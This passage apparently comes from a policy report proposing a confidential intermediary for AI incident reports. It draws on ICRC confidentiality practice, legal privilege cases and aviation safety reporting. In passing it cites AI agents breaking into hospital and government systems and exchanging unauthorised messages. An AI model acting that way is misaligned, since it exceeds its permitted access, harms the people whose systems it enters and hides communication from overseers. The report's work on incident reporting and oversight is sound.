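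The ICRC can wait a long time before speaking out. MERIP's *Excerpts from International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) press release* (1984) reproduces part of a statement the ICRC issued on 11 May 1983 about the war between Iran and Iraq, after working in both countries for more than thirty months. Both governments had repeatedly promised to respect the Conventions, and the ICRC had repeatedly raised its concerns with them, but it still faced "all kinds of obstacles" and "grave and repeated violations". Labs replace their models much faster than that, so an AI intermediary would need to set shorter limits on how long it waits.

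In all these steps, the ICRC's confidentiality depends on a commitment by the authorities to take account of its recommendations. Its 2008 policy describes the confidentiality as "proportional" to their willingness to do so. If they ignore the recommendations, the ICRC may go public or suspend its visits. An AI intermediary could adopt a similar rule, under which a lab that repeatedly reports the same failure without fixing it eventually loses some of its confidentiality. The rule would have to be explicit from the start, because a lab that expected permanent secrecy would feel betrayed.

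### How the policy has changed

The ICRC adopted its first guidelines of this kind in *Action by the International Committee of the Red Cross* (1981), although it had issued memoranda on the subject in 1939 and 1951. It has since published its rules so that governments and armed groups can predict what it will do.

Under the 1981 conditions, as Aeschlimann summarises them, the ICRC could condemn violations only if they were large-scale and repeated. The 2005 version also covers major violations that are likely to be repeated, so the ICRC no longer has to wait until they recur. The revision took account of several changes since 1981, including the growing variety of armed groups, the creation of international criminal courts and new means of communication.

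A December 2012 policy set out what the ICRC means by confidentiality and the limits of that confidentiality. The ICRC explains that its approach had come under debate amid demands for more openness. The policy kept the 2005 guidelines in place but added some qualifications, which appear in the notes to the text that the ICRC (2013) published. In exceptional cases, the ICRC may denounce major violations even if it sees no hope of a tangible result. It keeps less severe violations within the confidential dialogue until they become serious enough for the 2005 guidelines to apply.

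According to the notes, every ICRC employee signs a pledge of discretion, and whatever they learn on the job belongs to the ICRC, so they cannot use it as they see fit. As of 2012, ICRC files became public after 40 years, or 60 if they contained personal information. An AI body could copy the pledge almost word for word. It could also open its archives, but much sooner than the ICRC does, because a lesson about an AI agent would be useless after 40 years.

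### Passing on complaints

The ICRC rarely carries one side's complaint to the other, although many people would expect a neutral intermediary to do so. Under the 2005 guidelines, it does this only when the two parties have no other means of communication. It does not pass on complaints from outsiders, such as a third government or a campaign group, but it may take them into account in its own talks if the facts are well established. It generally does not publish the complaints it receives.

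Under the same rule, an AI intermediary would have had little to do in the Medicare case, because OpenAI could email Services Australia directly. The intermediary would have a role if two governments had broken off contact and one found the other's AI agent on its networks.

The ICRC is a weaker precedent than it first appears because it mostly tries to change the behaviour of the party it is talking to, whereas the proposed body would spend much of its time receiving accounts from some parties and passing the lessons to others. The ICRC does not normally share anonymised lessons from one country's prisons with other countries' prison services.

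### Visiting and waiting

The ICRC generally collects information on site. Under its 2008 policy, it does not carry out protection work directly where it has no access to the people affected and no first-hand knowledge, except in special circumstances. The *Commentary on the Third Geneva Convention* (2021) describes Article 126 as a mechanism for on-site supervision. The proposed AI body would instead rely on reports from labs and governments, so it would learn only what they had noticed and chosen to disclose.

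To work in the same way as the ICRC, an AI body would need something like the five conditions for a prison visit.

| Condition for a prison visit | Possible equivalent at a lab |
|---|---|
| Access to all detainees in an agreed category | Access to records of all agents in an agreed category, such as those that can reach the internet |
| Access to all premises | Access to test environments, monitoring systems and logs |
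| Repeat visits | Return visits to check that a promised fix works |
| Private interviews | Conversations with engineers, without managers present |
| A list of detainees | A list of every incident and near miss that the lab has logged |

Such visits might have caught incidents that a reporting channel would have missed, such as the unauthorised messages between OpenAI's agents in late May. People rarely report events they consider unimportant. An outsider who interviewed the team that saw the messages, or read the logs, might have considered them important, and might have seen the same behaviour at another lab the month before.

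Labs would resist these conditions. A visitor who can read the logs can also learn about unreleased models, and copies of the notes would be valuable to a rival or a foreign intelligence service. Governments would be even more reluctant to open the systems of their armed forces or spy agencies. The private interview would be the easiest condition to adopt, along with the rule that the intermediary needs an engineer's consent before telling the lab's management about a problem the engineer described in confidence.

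An intermediary that waits for reports instead of making visits would also be more limited in how it could use what it learns. When the ICRC condemns a government, it relies on what its delegates saw or what reliable sources established. If an AI intermediary condemned a lab, its main evidence would often be the lab's own report. Other labs would conclude that candour was dangerous and stop reporting. Public condemnation is therefore a poor fit for such an intermediary unless independent evidence supports the charge.

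Discreet approaches to third parties are also awkward, because the outsider with the most influence over a lab may be its home government, which may also be its regulator. A lab would probably want the intermediary to agree in advance not to approach that government, or at least to do so only in emergencies.

### Whom confidentiality protects, and under what law

The ICRC can justify its silence as a way to protect the detainees it visits, because the authorities might bar its delegates from a prison it publicly denounced. But silence often harms the people affected by an AI incident. For example, a hospital whose booking system an AI agent has entered wants to know at once, so that it can change its passwords and check its records. Keeping the incident from the hospital would protect the lab while leaving the hospital at risk.

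Confidentiality would still help people whom a later incident might harm, if it encouraged labs to report failures that others could then avoid. But nobody can identify these people in advance or ask what they would prefer. The ICRC's fourth condition would often support telling the victim of a break-in, even if not the public. An AI body could keep a lab's internal account confidential while requiring the lab to notify anyone affected.

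The law on AI incidents is also much less settled. An ICRC delegate can show a prison commander a treaty that the commander's government has ratified, but an intermediary for AI incidents would have no comparable text. Existing definitions of an incident differ, and some may not cover the false tip to Philadelphia police.

A treaty may not be necessary. The ICRC counts disregard for widely accepted standards as a violation, even if the standards are not legally binding, and much of its work takes place outside armed conflict, where the Geneva Conventions do not apply. But the ICRC can rely on broad agreement that guards should not torture prisoners. An AI body could start from the few points on which labs agree. They all accept, for example, that their agents should not enter a stranger's computer system without permission. Dialogue about less obvious failures, such as a lab's slowness to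 notice a break-in, would be harder until labs and governments had agreed on what they expected.

### When access ends

Even the ICRC's access depends on whether the state that runs the prison cooperates. In June 2026 Israel's Supreme Court ruled that the government must allow the ICRC to visit Palestinian prisoners (Gulf Times, *Israel top court strikes down ban on ICRC prison visits*, 2026). The court found that the blanket ban on visits had no legal basis, went against decades of precedent and violated detainees' rights (The Jerusalem Post, *Israeli High Court overturns ban on Red Cross visits to security prisoners*). In early September, *Red Cross visits to terrorists to resume* (Israel National News, 2026) reported that visits were about to restart for the first time since 7 October 2023.

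The ICRC (2026) announced that one of its teams toured a military detention facility on 9 September but had no contact with any detainee. Visits had still not resumed by 29 September, almost four months after the ruling. Swan (2026) reported that day in *Give Red Cross access to Palestinian prisoners, Israel's Supreme Court demands* that the court had given the government until 11 October to explain how it would comply.

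The ICRC could not gain access despite its long record of visits and a court ruling in its favour. An AI intermediary would have neither. A lab could leave after an embarrassing leak or a change of management, and a judge could order it to return only if a law required it to take part.

The ICRC knows that it has lost access when a government stops letting it into prisons. But if a lab stopped sending reports without formally leaving, the intermediary could not tell whether the lab had become safer, had stopped looking for incidents or had decided to hide them. The lab could meanwhile go on advertising its membership.

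An AI intermediary could usefully adapt the ICRC's public statement on the quality of a dialogue. It could tell its members in advance that it will name any lab that stops answering its questions or ignores its recommendations, without disclosing any incident. It could also reserve the right to correct a lab that misrepresents their dealings, for example by claiming that the intermediary found its safeguards adequate. Labs could accept both rules without risking disclosure of their reports. But the public would learn from such a statement only that a lab had stopped cooperating, and someone would still have to investigate the lab to find out what had gone wrong.

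## What keeps a confidential report out of court

If a lab's AI agent broke into a hospital's booking system and the hospital sued, the hospital's lawyers could seek the lab's incident report from the intermediary, the lab, or any government office that had a copy. A law that protects the copy held by one of them may not protect the others. For example, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is the only organisation named in the International Criminal Court's rules on privilege, but in 2013 an American military judge ordered the US government to surrender its correspondence with the ICRC.

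### The witness who was willing to testify

In 1999 prosecutors at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), a United Nations court, wanted a former ICRC employee to testify in a case against five men. The former employee was willing, but the ICRC objected. In *The Prosecutor v. Simic et al* (1999), the ICTY decided whether the ICRC could stop a willing witness from testifying.

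The prosecutors sympathised with the ICRC's fear of losing access to prisons, but wanted the judges to decide case by case. They argued that protective measures, such as hearing the witness in private, would usually be enough. The ICRC proposed a stricter test, under which a court could hear such evidence only if the crimes were of the utmost gravity, the prosecution could not mount its case without it, and admitting it would not harm the ICRC's work. The third condition alone would have ruled out most testimony.

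Two of the three judges, Patrick Robinson and Mohamed Bennouna, gave the ICRC even more than this test would have. Their reasoning had five steps:

1. States gave the ICRC its tasks through the Geneva Conventions and the later protocols to them.
2. The ICRC cannot carry out those tasks without access to prisons and camps, and it would probably lose that access if its staff testified. Confidentiality is therefore necessary to its mandate.
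3. States that ratified the Conventions must have accepted that the ICRC would have the powers it needs. They therefore took on a treaty obligation to keep its information out of court.
4. By then 188 states had ratified the Conventions, and the ICRC had consistently kept its staff from testifying since the Second World War. The judges concluded that its right to non-disclosure was also part of customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they consider them binding.
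5. The tribunal had to apply customary law, and this rule had no exceptions. The judges therefore could not balance the ICRC's interest against the need for evidence, or consider protective measures.

The right covers only what employees learn in their official work, because that information belongs to the ICRC. An employee who witnessed a crime while off duty could testify about it. The prosecutors also argued that the ICRC had undermined its claim by publicly condemning violations in some wars. The judges disagreed, because its public statements do not attribute specific acts to specific people.

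An AI intermediary could not rely on this decision. The first step depends on a treaty that gives the organisation its job, and no such treaty exists for AI incidents. If a group of labs set up the intermediary by contract, a court would have no reason to think any state had accepted its confidentiality. The ICTY judges also limited the decision's reach. As the ICRC notes in its memorandum on the privilege, they wrote that the finding "does not open the floodgates in respect of other organizations", and the United Nations tribunal for Rwanda later repeated those words.

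The second step would also be harder to prove. The ICRC could point to decades of prison visits and to governments that had let it in on these terms, but a new intermediary could only predict that labs would stop reporting if courts could read their reports.

### Judge Hunt's two hard cases

The third judge, David Hunt, agreed that this witness should not testify, but did not accept that the ICRC's protection was absolute. Many states had agreed not to make ICRC staff testify in their national courts, but Hunt thought it "an enormous step" to assume that they had also meant to bind international criminal courts, which did not appear until almost half a century after the 1949 Conventions.

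Hunt described two situations in which a court might need the final say. In one, an ICRC employee's evidence is vital to prove that the accused is innocent. In the other, the evidence is vital to prove guilt in a trial of "transcendental importance". Hunt expected the need for the evidence to outweigh the ICRC's interest only rarely, and did not claim that a court should always admit it in these cases.

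Both situations could arise with AI incidents. Police might charge a network administrator with breaking into the hospital's booking system while the intermediary holds a report from a lab admitting that its agent did it. An absolute privilege would let the intermediary stay silent while an innocent person went to prison. In another case, an AI agent's attack might kill hundreds of people, and the only proof that the lab's managers knew about the failed safeguard might be a near-miss report they had filed a month earlier.

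The first of these is the stronger case for an exception. Disclosing that the agent was responsible would clear the administrator, and the court would not need the rest of the report. This exception would also discourage few labs from reporting, since a lab's lawyers would rarely expect a stranger to be prosecuted for what its agent had done. An exception for proving guilt would be a greater threat to reporting, because the person it exposes may be the one who decides whether to report.

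### What the International Criminal Court's rule allows

The International Criminal Court (ICC), a permanent court for war crimes and other grave offences, wrote the ICRC's privilege into Rule 73 of its rules of procedure and evidence in 2002. According to the ICRC, more than 100 states negotiated the rules and gave no other organisation this privilege.

Rule 73 protects any information that the ICRC obtains through its work, including the testimony of current and former staff. The protection ends if the ICRC waives it or has already made the information public. If the Court decides that ICRC material is of great importance to a case, the two must consult. They consider how relevant the material is, whether the Court could get it elsewhere, the interests of justice and of victims, and the effect on the work of both institutions.

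These consultations resemble the balancing that Hunt wanted, and the judge in the Guantanamo case later read the rule that way. The ICRC considers its privilege under the rule absolute, and the text supports that reading, because the material stays privileged if the ICRC still objects in writing after the consultation. The Court can ask for the material and explain why it matters, but it cannot overrule a refusal.

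The privilege also does not exclude the same evidence from a source that obtained it independently. A prisoner who tells an ICRC delegate about a beating can tell the Court too. This limit makes the privilege easier to justify, because it excludes only the ICRC's account and the Court can still hear the facts from others.

The same limit would expose far more for an AI intermediary, because the lab would already have most of the information it sent, whereas a government may first learn of some findings from the ICRC's report. The hospital could still examine its own servers, demand the lab's logs and question the lab's engineers. A privilege modelled on Rule 73 would protect little beyond the intermediary's files, staff and own analysis.

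### Guantanamo and the government's copies

The ICTY case was about what a former employee remembered. The Guantanamo case was about documents that the ICRC had sent to a government, and the ICRC was much less successful there.

The dispute arose in the military trial of Khalid Shaikh Mohammad and four others accused over the 11 September 2001 attacks. Their lawyers asked to examine the men's living conditions. Prosecutors replied that this was not the lawyers' job and pointed out that the ICRC visited the facility regularly. The lawyers then asked for all correspondence between the ICRC and the Department of Defense about those conditions, hoping that ten years of inspection reports would contain reasons to spare their clients the death penalty.

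In April 2013, the ICRC filed the *Motion of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2013), asking for permission to intervene. It claimed an absolute right to keep the documents out of the case, even though the government had them. Lawfare reported that at a hearing in June, the chief prosecutor agreed that disclosure would damage the ICRC's work. The judge, James Pohl, asked why the ICRC should be able to choose which Defense Department officials saw its reports.

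Pohl rejected the ICRC's claim on 6 November, for reasons given in the Military Commissions Trial Judiciary's *United States of America v. Khalid Shaikh Mohammad et al* (2013). An American statute and an executive order grant the ICRC immunities, but neither specifically protects its documents from disclosure. Federal courts had let the government withhold ICRC reports from people who requested them under the Freedom of Information Act, but an exemption from that act is not an evidentiary privilege. Pohl knew of no national court that had ruled on such a privilege for the ICRC.

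Pohl also found that the international tribunals disagreed about whether the ICRC's protection was absolute. The ICRC counts later decisions by the ICTY and the Rwanda tribunal as confirming the ICTY's 1999 ruling, but Pohl thought they added little. One mentioned the ruling in passing while deciding whether a war correspondent had to testify. In the Rwanda cases, the judges either did not need to decide the question or found that the witness had not worked for the ICRC. Pohl's reading of these cases seems fair, although the 1999 majority had reached a clear conclusion. In *ICRC's Public Reply Regarding Order to Turn Over Confidential Reports*, published by Just Security, an ICRC legal adviser called it "disconcerting" that Pohl had given one judge's separate opinion more weight than the majority's decision.

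Pohl then turned to a test that American judges often use when deciding whether to recognise a privilege. It comes from the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore and has four conditions:

1. The people communicating expected confidentiality.
2. Their relationship depends on it.
3. The community wants to encourage that relationship.
4. Disclosure would do more harm to the relationship than good to the case.

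Pohl thought that the first three clearly favoured the ICRC. The fourth did not, because the accused could be executed.

An AI intermediary might do better on the fourth condition, since most lawsuits over AI incidents would be about money, but worse on the third, because nobody has yet shown that a confidential channel for labs is worth encouraging. American courts are also reluctant to create new privileges. In *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990), the US Supreme Court refused to create one for the confidential reviews that universities use to decide whom to promote. When it recognised a privilege for psychotherapists in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), it noted that all 50 states had already enacted one in some form. An intermediary would therefore do better to seek a statutory privilege before its first lawsuit than to rely on a judge to create one.

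The order required the government to deliver all the correspondence to the court under seal, so that Pohl could decide which parts mattered to the case before giving any of it to the defence. It barred the prosecutors from reading or copying the correspondence in the process.

*Mr. al Baluchi's Motion to Compel Communications* (2019), a later defence filing, reports that the government then claimed a separate privilege for official information, but that Pohl read the documents and decided the defence was entitled to all of them except the ICRC's recommendations. The two sides received them under seal, so the public could not read them. An equivalent order in an AI case would give the opposing lawyers the account of what went wrong and withhold only the advice on how to fix it, although most labs would probably rather disclose the advice and withhold the account.

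The 2019 filing also shows how lawyers can use the absence of a report. The defendants could be convicted only if the United States had been at war with al-Qaeda when the alleged crimes took place. One of them, Ammar al-Baluchi, asked for any messages in which the ICRC had told the US government that such a war existed between 1996 and 2002. His lawyers expected to find none from before the September 11 attacks, and planned to argue that their absence was evidence that there had been no war. Similarly, if a lab had never reported a near miss to the intermediary, a hospital suing it might argue that the lab had not been monitoring its agents. A privilege for AI reports should therefore cover whether a lab reported at all, as well as what it wrote.

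### Status agreements and the British Act

A status agreement is a treaty by which a state grants an organisation legal immunities on its territory. Some states grant them by statute instead. The ICRC counted 103 countries that had given it immunities in one of these ways by April 2015, and was negotiating with 13 more. The agreements generally protect the ICRC and its staff from legal proceedings and forbid the authorities to search or seize its files. Many also state explicitly that its staff do not have to give evidence.

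These terms protect what the ICRC keeps in its own offices, but not the reports it sends to governments. In its recent agreements, the state therefore promises to keep ICRC reports and letters confidential and not to allow their use in legal proceedings without the ICRC's written consent. The ICRC puts a similar clause in the reports themselves. Pohl found no satisfactory equivalent in the American statute or executive order.

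The United Kingdom has tried to protect the government's copies by statute. Under UK Parliament's *Commonwealth Parliamentary Association and International Committee of the Red Cross (Status) Act* (2025), ministers can use an Order in Council, a form of secondary legislation, to exempt confidential information the government has obtained from the ICRC. The exemption can cover freedom of information requests and court orders in civil cases, but not orders in criminal proceedings. It does not apply to anything the ICRC has published or agreed to disclose.

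In a criminal trial, the government could still use an older rule, public interest immunity. It would ask the judge to withhold the document because disclosure would harm the public, and the judge would weigh that harm against the need for a fair trial. British law would treat the government's copies in criminal cases much as Hunt recommended. The ICRC's own files could have stronger protection, because the Act also allows the order to make them as inviolable as an embassy's archives.

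The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) wanted the exemption partly for its own benefit. Its explanatory notes to the bill (2024) warn that without the exemption the ICRC would probably share less with the British government, including analysis that the government finds useful. According to the notes, ministers needed a new Act because the 1968 law they usually use to grant immunities to international organisations did not cover the ICRC, which does not have governments as members. An AI intermediary set up by labs or a charity would face the same obstacle in Britain.

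The exemption does not yet exist. In July 2024, a minister told the House of Lords that the FCDO would lay the draft order before Parliament "as soon as possible", according to Parallel Parliament's record of the debate on the bill. On 13 October 2026, the FCDO said in a written answer on the Act that it was still negotiating with the ICRC and would lay the order once the talks were complete (UK Parliament, 2026). Both Houses must then approve it. A new organisation should expect this to take years, even with a friendly government.

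The ICRC has had more success elsewhere. According to the FCDO's notes, more than 110 states had granted it suitable immunities by 2024, including the United States, China, Russia and France, the other four permanent members of the UN Security Council. Governments that distrust one another can evidently grant immunities to the same organisation. It is less certain that they would do so for an organisation that handles AI incidents.

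### A promise without a law

The Belfast Project shows what can happen when an institution promises confidentiality without a legal privilege to support it. Between 2001 and 2006, researchers working for Boston College, a university in Massachusetts, recorded interviews with former members of paramilitary groups in the Northern Ireland conflict. Some interviewees described crimes. The college planned to keep each person's interviews closed until they died or agreed to the release.

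The college's contract with the project's director, Ed Moloney, required it to guarantee confidentiality only "to the extent American law allows". The forms the interviewees signed left out those words, so people who were taking a serious risk were not warned that the law might limit their confidentiality.

In 2011 the British authorities asked the United States for Boston College's interviews about Jean McConville, a mother of ten whom the Irish Republican Army had abducted and killed in 1972. They made the request under a mutual legal assistance treaty, in which two countries agree to collect evidence for each other's criminal investigations. American prosecutors then served subpoenas on the college. It handed over its interviews with Brendan Hughes, who had died, but contested the subpoenas for the rest.

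Moloney and Anthony McIntyre, who had conducted many of the interviews, brought their own challenge, which the US Court of Appeals for the First Circuit rejected in 2012. It held that the treaty gave them no right to block the request, and that a promise of confidentiality did not outweigh the needs of a criminal investigation. The college brought its own appeal, and in 2013 the same court reduced the material the college had to hand over from 85 interviews to parts of 11.

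A Belfast judge later refused to admit the recordings in a trial over McConville's death, which ended in an acquittal. But the project did not recover from the disclosure, and in 2014 the college offered to return the recordings to the people who had made them.

An American AI intermediary protected only by a contract would be in much the same position. Australian police investigating the Medicare breach, for example, could ask the US authorities to obtain anything OpenAI had told the intermediary. The intermediary could ask a judge to narrow the request, as Boston College did, but would have no privilege to cite. Until it had a privilege, it would need to tell labs in writing that a court could order it to disclose their reports. Some labs would then decide not to report, but they would at least know the risk when deciding.

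Anonymous reports would help only somewhat, because a report on a break-in usually contains dates, targets and technical details that a plaintiff could match against the victim's server logs.

### How American hospitals protect their reports

The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 is a better model for the copies that labs would keep. It lets hospitals and other healthcare providers voluntarily report errors and near misses to patient safety organisations, which analyse them and advise on how to avoid repeating them. These organisations can be private, but they must meet conditions that the Department of Health and Human Services checks.

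The Act protects "patient safety work product", which includes the reports and analyses that a hospital prepares for a patient safety organisation. Courts and regulators generally cannot demand this material or admit it as evidence in federal or state civil, criminal or administrative proceedings. The privilege covers the hospital's copy as well as the organisation's, and usually survives if somebody discloses the material improperly. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly reveals work product that identifies a patient, provider or reporter can face a financial penalty.

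Original records are not privileged. If a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug, the patient's lawyers can obtain the medical chart and question the nurse. They cannot obtain the hospital's later analysis of why two drugs with similar names were on the same shelf, if the hospital prepared it for a patient safety organisation. The hospital cannot make the chart privileged by sending the organisation a copy with the analysis.

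The same division would work fairly well for AI. The original records would include the agent's logs, the instructions it received, the alerts from the lab's monitoring system and the engineers' messages during the incident. A hospital suing the lab could obtain all of these. The privilege would cover the account the lab wrote for the intermediary afterwards, including its analysis of why the safeguard failed and which other systems had the same weakness. The lab could be candid in that account without helping the plaintiff prove its case, and the plaintiff would have the same evidence as if the lab had never reported.

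The line would be harder to draw in a lab than in a hospital. Doctors have to keep medical charts whether or not anything goes wrong, and courts know what a chart should contain. Labs have no equally settled practice. A lab might save few logs and put most of its detailed findings into the privileged account, leaving a plaintiff with very little. The privilege would therefore need to come with a duty to preserve specified records, such as the duty GovAI recommended in September.

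American courts have also ruled on cases where a hospital voluntarily reports an event that another law requires it to record. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), the Kentucky Supreme Court held that the Act did not protect incident information that state rules already required the hospital to document. The Florida Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), where the state constitution gave patients a right to see records of harmful medical errors. Under federal guidance from 2016, records that a provider creates to meet outside obligations are also unprotected.

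Labs would face the same problem from January, when New York and Illinois begin requiring them to report critical safety incidents. Under a law modelled on the Patient Safety Act, sending the intermediary a copy of a New York filing would not make the filing privileged. The lab would need to write two documents, a factual notice for the state and a fuller analysis for the intermediary. Its lawyers would have to keep the two consistent and would probably try to make the notice as brief as the law allowed.

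The Patient Safety Act lets a judge order disclosure in a criminal case after examining the material privately and finding that it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the proceedings and is not reasonably available from another source. This exception would cover many of the cases that worried Hunt, but a defendant might need a report that proves innocence without containing evidence of a crime. An AI statute should cover that situation explicitly.

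### The legal instruments an AI intermediary would need

An intermediary would need protection for its own files and staff, for the copies that labs and governments keep, and against requests from other countries.

| Instrument | What it would do | Who could create it | Does it need a treaty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Define the intermediary's job and state that confidentiality is necessary for it | Labs and governments in a charter, a legislature, or states jointly | Only to bind states under international law |
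| Host-state immunity | Protect the intermediary's files, premises and staff | The state where it is based, and any other state where it operates | No, but a status agreement would be harder to withdraw |
| National privilege statutes | Protect reports and analyses held by the intermediary, labs and government agencies | Each country's legislature | No, but a treaty could require countries to pass them |
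| Protection from foreign requests | Stop one country from obtaining through another what it could not demand itself | The country that receives the request, or both countries together | Yes, if countries are to bind one another |
| Stated exceptions | Specify when a court may order disclosure | Whoever writes each privilege or immunity | Only for exceptions to a treaty protection |

The intermediary's mandate should be narrow. In the ICTY case, the judges protected what the employee had learned while doing the ICRC's official work. If an AI intermediary also sold security advice or certified models, a court would have to decide which of its files came from incident reporting. A statute could avoid this problem by protecting only reports that follow a set procedure, much as the Patient Safety Act does.

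Host-state immunity should cover former employees, contractors and anyone on loan from another organisation, as the ICRC's privilege does. Otherwise a court could subpoena an engineer who returned to a lab after a year at the intermediary. Only the intermediary's most senior officials should be able to waive the immunity, and only in writing. Labs might also ask for a right to object before the intermediary waives protection for their reports.

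In the United States, the privilege should come from Congress. California could protect a report in its own courts, but a plaintiff might sue in another state or under federal law. A federal statute could bind both federal and state courts, as the Patient Safety Act generally does. It would need to cover both what labs and agencies send to the intermediary and what the intermediary sends back. The British Act covers only information that the government obtained from the ICRC, so copying its wording would leave a government's own incident reports outside the exemption.

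The exceptions should be few enough for a lab to read before it decides to report. A reasonable list would let a court order disclosure when:

- the lab or government that made the report consents;
- an accused person needs the information to prove innocence and cannot get it elsewhere;
- a judge, after reading the report privately, finds evidence of a serious crime that is unavailable from any other source;
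- an employee needs it to show that the lab retaliated against them for reporting.

The third exception would deter some reports, and a legislature might reasonably limit it to crimes that caused deaths. Leaving it out entirely would be risky, because if the public learned after a disaster that a report proving guilt had been kept hidden, it might demand that the legislature repeal the whole privilege.

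None of these instruments would protect a lab from a regulator's fine for the incident itself. That would require the kind of limited immunity that aviation authorities offer pilots.

A service for American labs could begin without a treaty. One federal statute could define the intermediary's task, protect its files, cover the labs' copies and set the exceptions. If it also applied the privilege to evidence requests from abroad, the intermediary would be in a much stronger position than Boston College was. A speaker in the Lords debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament pointed out that even the ICRC's immunities in Britain are not set out in a treaty, and that the government plans to rely on the Act and a written arrangement with the ICRC.

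An American statute would not be enough to protect reports from rival states. It cannot prevent a court in Beijing from ordering a Chinese company to produce its copy, and Congress could repeal the intermediary's immunity after a change of government. A state that reported a failure in its own systems would want the host country to have a binding obligation to leave the files alone, and the other participating states to promise not to seek its reports or use them in legal proceedings. These commitments need a treaty, but it could be short, and the ICRC's status agreements already contain much of the wording.

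## Why protection changes what gets reported

A legal privilege can keep a report out of court, but someone must first decide to write it. American aviation has spent fifty years persuading people to file reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), the model for the draft SAFE exchange, now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, many from pilots describing their own mistakes.

### The near miss that other airlines never heard about

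On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, when its crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain.

United had told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* (Connell, 2017) adds that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, had also heard about the United flight. Telling the regulator had not been enough to warn TWA. The new state AI laws could fail in the same way, because a report that a lab files in California or New York may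 never reach another lab.

The FAA started its own reporting programme in spring 1975 and offered to waive some penalties for people who reported promptly, but it received few reports. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, explains that many people in aviation believed the FAA had manipulated or left out data they had supplied for an earlier study of near misses. Most aviation organisations opposed the new programme. The FAA then asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to collect and analyse the reports instead. NASA's programme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), opened on 15 April 1976. The FAA still funds it and decides whom to penalise.

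### What happens to a pilot's report

Suppose a pilot descends below the assigned altitude, notices the mistake and climbs back. The pilot describes the event on a paper or online form with a separate strip for a name and contact details. To qualify for the FAA's penalty waiver, the pilot must send the form to NASA within ten days.

NASA first screens each report. It sends reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes. The FAA receives both kinds, with the reporter's name still attached.

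Any other report goes to analysts with experience as pilots, controllers or mechanics. They telephone the reporter if they need more detail. In 1979 they wanted to do this for about 16% of reports, and they reached about 70% of the people they tried.

NASA then stamps the identification strip with the date and mails it back to the pilot as proof of filing. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA keeps no copy of the strip. The analysts also delete the names of people and companies and any other identifying details, so after that NASA has no record of the pilot's name to give a court. The FAA says that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality while NASA has run it.

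The analysts do not check the pilot's account with anyone else. Reynard explains in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that the system's mandate forbids this and that the system has no resources for investigations. If the report suggests a fixable hazard, such as a confusing chart, NASA sends an alert to the organisation responsible but cannot order it to act.

NASA sent 2,100 alerts between 2007 and 2016 and received 887 responses, according to Connell. In 21% of the responses, the recipient had acted because of the alert. In another 12%, the recipient had started to act but not finished, and in 15%, the recipient had begun before the alert arrived. Recipients disputed the facts in a further 21%, which is unsurprising given that nobody had verified the reports. NASA also prints extracts in a monthly newsletter and puts a selection of the de-identified reports in a public database.

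### What the immunity covers

A pilot who reports gets two kinds of protection. "Use immunity" stops the FAA from using the report, or anything derived from it, as evidence in an enforcement case. "Transactional immunity" protects the pilot from a penalty even if the FAA learns about the violation from someone else, such as a controller who saw the aircraft descend on radar. The FAA may still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's licence if:

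- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
- the pilot can prove that the report went to NASA within ten days.

Reynard, who directed ASRS, thought that a reporting system might succeed without transactional immunity but that use immunity was essential.

The first condition can exclude a pilot even when the conduct was not deliberate. Shackelford, an aviation law firm, describes a case in which the NTSB upheld a finding that a pilot's conduct was neither deliberate nor inadvertent, so the pilot did not qualify for the waiver. A lab could easily end up in the same position, for example if its engineers deliberately gave an agent internet access during a test but did not intend it to break into anything. Any safe harbour for labs would need a rule on whether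 it covers the unintended results of deliberate choices.

The second condition would matter even more, because a regulator might treat a break-in at another organisation as the equivalent of an accident. A safe harbour on the FAA's terms would then cover near misses but might not cover the Hugging Face or Medicare breaches.

### Evidence that protection raises reporting

Most of the evidence comes from before-and-after comparisons in which several things usually changed at once. From 1968 to 1971, the FAA ran a scheme for reporting near misses between aircraft, but it stopped giving immunity to people who reported after about a year. According to Eisenbraun, reports fell dramatically, and the FAA abandoned the scheme because it no longer produced useful results.

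Reports increased about tenfold when NASA took over aviation safety reporting from the FAA in 1976. The FAA had also offered a penalty waiver, so the increase is better evidence for changing who receives the reports than for the waiver, which its supporters credited. That conclusion is uncertain, because aviation organisations also started recommending the system to their members.

The waiver changed in 1979. Until then, one person's timely report could protect everyone involved in an incident. Langhorne Bond, who ran the FAA, wanted to abolish the waiver. He said it had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the FAA completed 324. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation.

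Congressman John Burton, whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, replied that about 28% of the halted cases had failed because the FAA had not asked NASA within 45 days whether anyone had filed a report. The two sides compromised by keeping the waiver but limiting it to the person who filed.

Reporting rose after the waiver was narrowed. ASRS had received about 17,000 reports by 1979, or more than 5,000 a year, and over 297,000 by the mid-1990s, or roughly 17,000 a year after the change. The narrower waiver may have contributed to the increase, because each crew member now had to file a separate report to be protected. These totals don't show whether the reports became less candid.

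In 1997 Denmark's freedom of information law forced its aviation regulator to reveal the contents of reports. The next year the regulator received half as many reports as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007). In 2001 parliament unanimously made the reports confidential again and barred prosecutions based on them. In the first year under the new rules, Danish air traffic control received 980 reports, up from 15.

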